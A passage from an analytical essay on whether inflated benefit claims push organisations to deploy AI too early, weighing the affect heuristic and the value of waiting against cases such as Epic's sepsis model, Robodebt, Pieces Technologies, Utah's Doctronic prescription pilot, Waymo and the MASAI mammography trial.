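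Gans does not test the model on data. The BCG experiment and similar studies inspired the model, but they do not compare how often workers encounter the AI's weak spots with how often a benchmark covers them.

### People who like a technology fear it less

The managers in the examples so far raise their estimate of the benefit without changing their view of the harm, but real people may not judge the two separately. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both from a general feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Whatever makes the technology more attractive would then also make it seem safer.

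Just over 200 American students read short texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only the benefits or only the risks, and made them sound either high or low. The students rated both benefits and risks before and after reading. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved in the same direction in 23%. So telling students that a technology was more useful often made them think it less risky, but more than half the time it didn't.

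In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered people's ratings of risk by 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but reading about low benefits did not raise them. If the same is true for AI, correcting an inflated estimate of benefits might not restore people's concern about risk, although the experiment did not test the effect of correcting an exaggerated claim. Efendić and colleagues also caution that the results do not prove that feelings are the cause, since people could reach the same ratings by reasoning.

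An effect this small would change the decision only in close cases. Points on a rating scale don't convert into dollars, but suppose that enthusiasm lowers the managers' average estimate of harm by a tenth, from $4 to $3.60. If they estimate the benefit at $10, they would deploy either way. If they estimate it at $4.80, the lower estimate of harm raises the expected net benefit from −$0.20 to +$0.20, and they deploy.

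Time pressure may strengthen the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, some with only about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Hospital managers have more than five seconds, but they might still rely more on their first impressions when facing a signing deadline. Writing the risk and benefit assessments separately may not prevent this. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* that the correlation was about the same whether people rated risks and benefits together or separately.

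Studies differ on whether people see less risk in AI when they see more benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (2024) reports that both experts and the public rated AI's risks lower where they rated its benefits higher. Risk also counted for less in the experts' overall judgment of AI than in the public's. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.50 among Chinese participants and −0.34 among German ones, though the German figure could be due to chance. By contrast, *Beyond Risk Reduction* cites a growing number of studies in which people see AI as both very beneficial and very risky. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that survey respondents who saw more risk in medical AI had a more positive attitude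 towards it.

None of these correlations shows that raising someone's estimate of the benefit lowers their estimate of the risk. Some uses of AI are both safer and more useful than others, so even accurate ratings of risk and benefit would be correlated.

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026), 1,150 people in Germany read either a positive or a negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. The article affected how they rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value. But a third of the articles were about safety, so some readers had learned about the risk directly, and no group read a neutral article.

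People who had read a negative article gave benefits less weight in their overall judgment the higher they thought the risk was, while those who had read a positive article gave benefits the same weight regardless of perceived risk. Positive coverage may therefore make people more willing to accept a large risk in return for a large benefit, which bears on the break-even argument.

The closest test with an AI system is an experiment by Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*. They asked 491 people to imagine consulting an AI about their health. Some read a text that stressed its convenience and practical value, and others read about wrong answers and missed warning signs. The second group rated the risk higher, but on average the two groups did not differ in their attitude to the AI or their intention to use it. Again,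 one group had read about the risks directly, so the result doesn't show that praise for the benefits made the AI seem safer. It also gives some reason to doubt the next step in the argument, that people who see less risk in an AI are more willing to use it.

Participants in these AI studies judged a technology in general or a tool for personal use. Hospital managers who are spending public money and can be sued may think more carefully, or they may have more reason to talk themselves into a purchase they already want. Researchers could cheaply adapt Finucane and colleagues' experiment for real managers by giving them a vendor's benefit figure and asking them about risk.

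### When the decision is hard to undo

All of these calculations treat deployment as a single choice, but a hospital can often wait and decide later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way. They had in mind decisions such as whether to build on wild land, where a developer can postpone building but cannot restore the wilderness afterward.

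Suppose the assistant is worth $6 per visit, with the same $1 cost and the same uncertain harm of $0 to $8. Deploying it gains $1 per visit on average, so the simple rule is to go ahead. Suppose too that the hospital will learn the true harm in a year's time whatever it does, because other hospitals are about to publish their results. Over five years with the same number of visits in each, the choices compare like this:

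| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now and withdraw if the harm turns out to be too high | $1.00 | $6.25 | $7.25 |
| Deploy now with no way to withdraw | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $6.25 | $6.25 |

The hospital should deploy the assistant at once if it can withdraw it later. If it can't, it should wait, even though deploying today has a positive expected value. Waiting costs $1.00 in the first year but gains $2.25 over the other four, because the hospital can then act on what it learns.

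An inflated estimate hides this gain. If the managers estimate the benefit at $10, they think nothing they could learn would make them reject the assistant. They then expect waiting to cost $5 and gain them nothing, and they think it doesn't matter whether they could withdraw the assistant later.

Waiting has extra value when deploying now takes away a later choice. That would be true if the hospital dismissed experienced triage nurses, let the remaining ones lose their skill, or rebuilt its records system around the assistant. Harm that continues after the assistant is switched off, such as wrongful debts that stay on people's records, could also give waiting extra value. A death in the first year is irreversible, but it doesn't add to this value, because H already includes it and the hospital can still switch the assistant off in the second year. A hospital that keeps its nurses and can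 end the contract at short notice has avoided most of the problem without delaying deployment.

The argument also holds only if the information arrives while the hospital waits. If nobody can learn about the harm without using the assistant, a hospital that waits a year will know no more than it does now and will have lost a year's benefit, which can be large. In that case, a small deployment that the hospital can easily reverse is better than either waiting or deploying everywhere.

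### What has anyone observed?

Of these arguments, only the link between liking a technology and fearing it less comes from experiments on people, and the experiments with AI or robots do not isolate that link. The other arguments are mathematical, and some rest on more assumptions than others. The optimizer's curse is the safest because it requires only noisy estimates and a buyer who picks the highest one, though its size in real purchases is unknown. The break-even and waiting arguments apply only if managers ask whether new information could change their decision, and some may deploy without ever considering a study. Gans's argument applies only if the benchmark under-represents the buyer's hard cases, which is true of only some benchmarks.

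Each mechanism should leave different evidence. If managers used break-even reasoning, the hospital's records should show that they rejected a proposed study of harm because the estimated benefit was so large. If selection is the cause, the benefit in use should fall further below the pilot result where the buyer compared more products or ran smaller pilots. If uneven performance is the cause, errors should be concentrated among the kinds of patient that the test cases barely covered. If enthusiasm makes risks seem smaller, managers who have seen a higher benefit estimate should rate the same safety report as less worrying. Finding only that the benefit was lower than the hospital expected would not show which mechanism was responsible, or rule out that the vendor lied.

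## Have inflated claims led to early deployment?

Four deployments have public records detailed enough to look for evidence that inflated claims led to early use: a sepsis alarm in US hospitals, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, software that summarises patient records in Texas, and an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. The sepsis alarm and the Australian scheme are much simpler than an LLM, but researchers and officials have had longer to find out how they worked.

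An inflated figure caused an early deployment if the organisation would have waited or refused had it known the correct one. If the organisation had already decided to deploy, the figure only served to justify the decision. A press release could quote the figure in either case, so telling the two apart requires knowing when the decision-makers saw it and what they did about it.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

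Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to start treatment within hours. Epic sells US hospitals record-keeping software with a built-in model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. The model's fact sheet gave its accuracy as 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. This measure, called the area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, and it would be 50% if the scores were random.

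Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher risk score about 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients developed sepsis, and the model flagged only about 23 of them. It also flagged about 160 patients who did not develop sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

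One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. These codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when sepsis began. A model that raises its score after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics can look accurate without helping anyone. Wong and colleagues left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

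Any hospital with a few years of records could have run the same check before switching on the alerts, without putting patients at risk. Hospitals that relied on the fact sheet alone therefore deployed the model prematurely, without knowing how many cases it would miss among their own patients or how much time their staff would lose to false alarms.

It is harder to say whether the fact sheet persuaded them. No hospital seems to have published minutes showing that managers relied on the accuracy figure of 76% to 83%. The model came with software the hospitals already used, so trying it took little effort, and a hospital worried about sepsis deaths may have thought that any alarm was better than none. If the accuracy figure had been the main reason for using the model, many hospitals would probably have dropped it after 2021. But the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to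 predict depends on hospital factors*, which describes a later study, reports that Epic's tool was still in more than half of US hospitals. Some of them may have adjusted it or found it useful despite its errors, but its continued use suggests that published accuracy was not most hospitals' main concern.

The later study also found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic has since changed the model. Responding to a meta-analysis that found only modest performance, Epic told the journalist Vaidya that the analysis mostly covered first-generation models. The company said that hospitals can now adapt the model to their own patients, and that researchers independently validated it at four health systems in 2026.

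### Robodebt

Much more is public about Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, because a Royal Commission questioned the officials and examined their documents. Robodebt used simple arithmetic on a large scale. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The government took annual income figures from the tax office, divided them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the results with these reports.

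Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the government concludes that she hid A$13,000. It sends her a bill, and she has to prove that she doesn't owe it.

The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials projected savings of about A$1.2 billion. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of averaging, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out their advice. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and grew in later budgets.

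The Commission's 2023 report found that the scheme was known from the start to conflict with social security law, as Schneider explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Labor politician Mary Doyle, in her speech to parliament *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commissioner's description of an "embryonic idea rushed to Cabinet" and of public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The government received further legal advice in March 2019, when a recipient took it to court. Another Labor member, Alison Byrnes, says in her speech *Question without notice* that this advice became public only because of the Commission.

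The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal basis. It cancelled those debts, repaid what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Officials had projected that the budget measures would save about A$4.7 billion in total, but figures given to the Commission show a net loss of about A$565 million.

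Even the projected savings did not count as a benefit under the deployment rule. Recovering a genuine overpayment of A$1,000 moves that money from the recipient to the government. The public may gain from fairer payments and less fraud, but that gain is much smaller than the amount recovered. When the debt is false, there is no such gain, and the recipient loses the money and often much time and sleep.

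The projected savings clearly influenced the decision to introduce Robodebt, since the scheme's purpose was to save money. But Robodebt is a poor example of inflated claims causing early deployment, because the government's lawyers had examined the main risk and officials set their advice aside. The estimate was inflated because it counted debts that the government had no right to collect, so nobody could have corrected it without admitting that the scheme was unlawful. The demand for savings probably came first and led to both the estimate and the silence about the law. A more careful forecast would have helped only if it had exposed the legal problem.

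### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies supplied at least four Texas hospitals with an LLM product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, which is the same figure as a percentage.

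These claims are about harm, but they affect the decision in the same way as an inflated benefit. Underestimating H by $5 raises the estimated net benefit by as much as overestimating B by $5.

The Texas Attorney General's investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. It paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so the size of any exaggeration is unknown.

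The hospitals could have questioned the figure without knowing the true rate, by asking Pieces how many summaries people had checked. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is more than about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, somebody would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. Checking 1,000 summaries and finding no severe errors would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

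According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the hospitals received the software after Pieces had made the disputed claims. The claims may have persuaded them, but the timing would be the same if they had bought the software to save their doctors paperwork and never looked at the error rate. Pieces advertised that benefit too. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the company telling hospitals that the software drafts notes so that doctors and nurses "don't have to". The hospitals' reasons are not public, so this case shows that Pieces advertised a doubtful figure but not that the figure changed a decision.

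The advertised error rate might have mattered more after the purchase, when hospitals decided whether doctors should check the summaries. Suppose a severe error costs $10,000 and having a doctor check a summary costs $1. If one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, checking prevents at most 10 cents of harm per summary, which is less than it costs. If the true rate is one in 1,000, checking prevents up to $10 of harm per summary and is well worth it. A hospital that believed the advertisement could have made a mistake by letting its doctors stop checking summaries, even if it was right to buy the software.

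### Prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah agreement that lets an AI system renew prescriptions includes the seller's accuracy figure. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed the 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a startup whose LLM-based system answers people's health questions. The system can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Each renewal costs the patient $4. State and federal law would not normally allow these renewals, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

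The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a Doctronic proposal that cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. Doctronic's founders helped write the study, and an LLM did part of the judging. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treatment plans may have matched more often because doctors give similar advice for many minor illnesses.

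The study did not test renewals, where the system has to decide whether a drug that a patient has taken for years is still right. But after the launch, a state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed that its *prescription* recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). This looks like the urgent-care figure applied to prescriptions, although the reporter may have reworded the statement.

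There is some evidence that the figure influenced the state. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026), the office's director, Zach Boyd, said of Doctronic's first approach, "They had these statistics on how good their product had been." Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the data "impressed" the state's commerce department, without naming a source.

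But the state took precautions rather than treating 99.2% as proof. It asked independent doctors and pharmacists to review the plan, excluded controlled substances and injectable drugs, and divided the pilot into phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The system must also refer complicated cases to a physician.

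#### What the first months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians were still checking everything. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| Requests | The system's decision | The reviewing physician's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | Renew | Agreed |
| 6 | Renew | Wanted more information first |
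| 19 | Do not renew, refer to a physician | Agreed |
| 9 | Do not renew, refer to a physician | Thought the system overly cautious |

The system and the physician agreed on about 85% of requests. This is the first figure for the job the system actually does, but it isn't directly comparable with the 99.2% because comparing two treatment plans is a different test.

Doctronic reported that at least one of two physicians accepted 97% of the renewals the system recommended. Accepting either physician's approval will always give a higher figure than relying on one physician. In most of the cases where one physician wanted more information, the other thought the renewal was fine. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement is ordinary difference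 of opinion. The physicians worked with Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring, but by the same arithmetic that applies to Pieces' error rate, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% even if none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed. A physician would also be checking the system for those patients, so the result would be little evidence of how safe the system is working alone. The proposal lists what the company will measure in each phase but sets no minimum score for moving to the next one.

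#### Risks found after the launch

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live, and that a physician should reassess the patient at every refill. It also accused the state of letting "financial motivations" override patient safety. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome.

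The reply addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones, when renewals will reach pharmacies before any physician has seen them. The board may also be holding the system to a standard that few doctors meet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

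The same memo, written about five months after the first renewals, shows that the earlier review missed some risks. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the approved list. It also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but recommends requiring laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners and a common blood-pressure drug. Nothing about these drugs had changed since October. The office acted after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly criticised the list, so consulting them before the launch would have been an easy way to find the problem.

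A more general risk is that the system relies on what patients say and on a database of dispensed drugs, so it may lack blood tests, recent diagnoses or a doctor's decision to stop a treatment. The office admits that this information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot covers. It considered requiring access to the patient's health record or a free video appointment, but recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline, partly because a strict rule might shut out the about 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary-care provider.

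In making this case, the office cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed account for about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. These estimates cover the whole problem, and Doctronic's system could address only part of it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but told Fierce Healthcare that this includes people who can't afford the medicine. The system's benefit is smaller still, since it helps only patients who would otherwise have gone without a drug they needed. When the office reported on the first three months, it had no "robust evidence on benefits" and had left most measurements of them for later phases.

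This comes close to the break-even argument, in which a huge benefit makes a risk look tolerable. But the memo's final recommendation is based on the restricted drug list, similar practices elsewhere and the value of the data the pilot would produce. The large figures support the decision, but it is not clear that they caused it.

#### Would Utah have gone ahead anyway?

The 99.2% accuracy figure probably helped Doctronic get the state to consider its proposal, and the state later used what seems to be the same figure to defend the pilot publicly. But Utah had other reasons to approve it. A 2024 law had directed the office to run such experiments. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), leaves out the accuracy figure but stresses that Utah is the first state to do this, and mentions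 similar programmes in Arizona and Texas and one planned in Wyoming. If Doctronic had reported 90%, the state might well have signed much the same agreement, since physicians were going to check the first renewals.

It is also unclear whether the deployment was premature. The first phase resembles the pilot that the hospital in the triage example should have paid for, because it gathers evidence while a physician can still stop each mistake. Doctronic could have tested the system on old renewal requests before involving any patients, and the state could have consulted the licensing board earlier. The more important decision is when to let the system work without a physician's approval. If officials base that decision on the 99.2% figure or the nationwide cost of missed medicines, Utah will become a much better example of inflated claims leading to early deployment.

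The programme is growing in the meantime. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), by October 2026 it also covered the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### Sellers who don't pay for the harm

A seller can have good reasons to exaggerate even if it believes in its product. Let F be the fee for each use, K the seller's own cost and β the share of the harm that the seller has to pay for. The seller profits from each use if

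F − K − βH > 0

The benefit B doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the seller only through the buyer, who needs to *believe* that B is large enough. If β is close to zero, H hardly matters to the seller either, so the seller gains little from studying the harm and may lose a sale by reporting it.

Doctronic's terms of service show how small β can be. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 harms a patient, at a cost of $100,000, so that the expected harm is $100 per renewal. If every harmed patient made a claim and the $200 limit held, the company would pay an average of 20 cents per renewal out of its $4 fee.

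The agreement with the state had preserved all of patients' usual legal remedies, so a court might not have enforced these terms. The state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The slides for the medical board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. Doctronic also has its reputation to lose, since it wants to expand to other states and a few well-publicised deaths would probably prevent that.

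The public bodies that approve such systems are also partly shielded from the harm. Doctronic agreed to protect Utah's AI office and licensing division from any claims that arise from the pilot, so the officials who decide how closely to supervise it would bear little of the liability if it went wrong. Some physicians have a financial reason to oppose the pilot, because renewals bring them paid appointments. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from people who gain nothing from the decision, though they don't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

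The four cases differ in who produced the estimate and who stood to gain from it. Epic, Pieces and Doctronic were each selling a product. With Robodebt, the Australian government's own officials produced the savings estimate for ministers who wanted savings, so rules on what sellers may claim would not have stopped the scheme.

### How common is this?

These four deployments are not a random sample. Robodebt and Epic's sepsis model are well known because they went badly, and Pieces because a state investigated it. Cases like these can show that an inflated claim sometimes precedes a bad deployment, but not how often this happens or whether the claim contributed to the deployment.

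Suppose that 80% of AI purchases involve an inflated claim, and that 5% of purchases fail with or without one. Inflated claims would then cause none of the failures, but 80% of the failures would involve one, so someone who studied only failures might conclude that inflated claims were the main cause. They would see the mistake only if they also looked at the successful purchases, 80% of which would involve an inflated claim too.

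Organisations that saw an inflated claim, tested it and declined to buy are even harder to find, because there is no deployment to investigate. Utah's slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots. If the state published each company's claimed benefits, which proposals it rejected and what the approved systems later achieved, researchers could compare inflated claims with accurate ones in a group not selected for its failures.

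## When is waiting the costlier mistake?

Records of failed deployments show the harm from adopting a bad tool, but not the harm from turning down a good one. Robodebt's victims knew they had been affected because the government sent them bills. When a hospital turns down a tool that would have saved lives, the patients who die never learn of it, and nobody holds an inquiry.

Waiting too long to deploy AI can also do great harm. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, summarises a trial of a system that applies machine learning to nurses' records to warn when patients are getting worse. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue usual care. Over about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions. If a hospital with 2,000 such admissions a month could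 achieve the same reduction, each month of delay would mean about eight more deaths. A manager who delayed the system for a year to ask for more studies would probably not be blamed for the nearly one hundred additional deaths.

### Comparing the two losses

That manager would at least have a trial to go on. Most hospitals have to decide before anyone knows whether the tool works. Let p be the chance that it does, G the net benefit of a good tool per month, and L the net damage a bad one does per month. If the hospital deploys now, a bad tool stays in use for k months before somebody finds out and withdraws it. If the hospital first waits w months for a test that gives the right answer, it loses what a good tool would have done in that time. So

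expected loss from deploying now = (1 − p)kL

expected loss from waiting = pwG

Suppose a good triage assistant is worth $100,000 a month to the hospital and its patients, and a bad one costs them the same amount. In the first row of the table, the two losses are equal. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| | Chance it works | Months of waiting | Months a bad tool stays in use | Loss from deploying now | Loss from waiting |
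| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 80% | 6 | 24 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Less promising tool | 50% | 6 | 24 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |
| Slower test | 80% | 18 | 24 | $480,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Bad tool withdrawn quickly | 80% | 6 | 3 | $60,000 | $480,000 |
| Bad tool does five times the damage | 80% | 6 | 24 | $2,400,000 | $480,000 |

Waiting is the worse mistake when testing a tool is slow or when the hospital would quickly notice and remove a bad one. The second condition is harder to meet than it seems. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed.

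This calculation counts a death that the assistant causes as no worse than a death it fails to prevent. Many doctors would disagree. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad should double the loss from deploying, and would then want to be about 89% sure of the assistant, rather than 80%, before skipping the six-month test.

A bigger problem is that p and G come from the same people whose estimates tend to run high. If managers believe a good assistant would gain $300,000 a month when it would gain $100,000, they will put the cost of six months' delay at $1.44 million instead of $480,000. Most of their urgency then comes from the inflated estimate. Delay does cause a real loss, but that loss can't be used to defend a benefit figure that nobody has checked.

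### Self-driving cars

An early and influential version of the argument concerned self-driving cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early launch saves 1.1 million American lives and the late one saves 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and launching early saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

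The result owes a lot to an assumption that the cars improve by being on the road, so that a delay also slows their improvement. The comparison also starts from cars that are already safer than people. In the terms of the sum above, p is 1. The model answers people who want perfection, but it doesn't help a regulator who isn't sure whether a car is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, and Kalra said at the time that there was no accepted way to tell. (Her husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

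Road data now exist for one company, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

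Companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read each crash description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. The judgment is subjective, but even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they kept, Waymo would still have had about a third fewer than human drivers.

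Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It counts about 3 crashes with serious injuries over that distance and estimates that human drivers would have had 58. At those rates, every 100 million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars meant about 310 more crashes with injuries, about 20 of them with serious injuries. Waymo chose the comparison, but outsiders can check the public crash reports it uses.

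The IIHS study's results are limited because the cars did not use freeways and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether their cars are safer than human drivers. A good average can also hide a particular danger. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator began asking in November 2026 whether Waymo's fix had kept its cars from driving past stopped school buses, since most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo had reported no collisions from this fault.

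Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway-safety offices (GHSA), says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. On the evidence so far, he is right about Waymo. A rule that kept its cars off the road until they were perfect would have caused many injuries.

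But Waymo did not follow RAND's early scenario either. It drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, so it could measure its crashes while few people were exposed to them. Other companies' accidents show how haste can cause delay. Teoh and colleagues write that an Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise crash in 2023 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. Kalra had warned that this kind of backlash could lead to the most deaths of all. Someone concerned about the harm from delay therefore also has a reason to avoid launching a bad product.

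### Breast screening in Sweden

A few medical AI tools have shown benefits in serious tests, and the best-known is for reading mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to one in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

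The main measure was interval cancers, which turn up after a clear result and before the next screening. They tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
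| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI against 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The evidence for a rise in the share of cancers found is stronger.

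The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that would have surfaced later, in which case the benefit is still to come. Some may be growths that would never have caused harm, and for those women AI led only to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two, because they will find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI caught them early. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

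Even so, the case for deployment is strong. The AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, in a specialty that is short of staff, without increasing the number of healthy women sent for further tests. A health service could reasonably adopt it for these results alone.

The last women joined the trial in December 2022, but the final results did not come out until January 2026. In a country that screens a million women a year, each year of delay would mean about 210 extra interval cancers if the central estimate is right, though the true figure could be anywhere from 620 extra to 320 fewer. Many Swedish regions had already started using the AI by the time the final results were announced. They knew from the trial's earlier reports that it found more cancers with less work, and a region can switch the software off if later results are bad. Starting early was therefore defensible there,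 but it would not be for a tool with no trial behind it.

### Faster help and faster appointments

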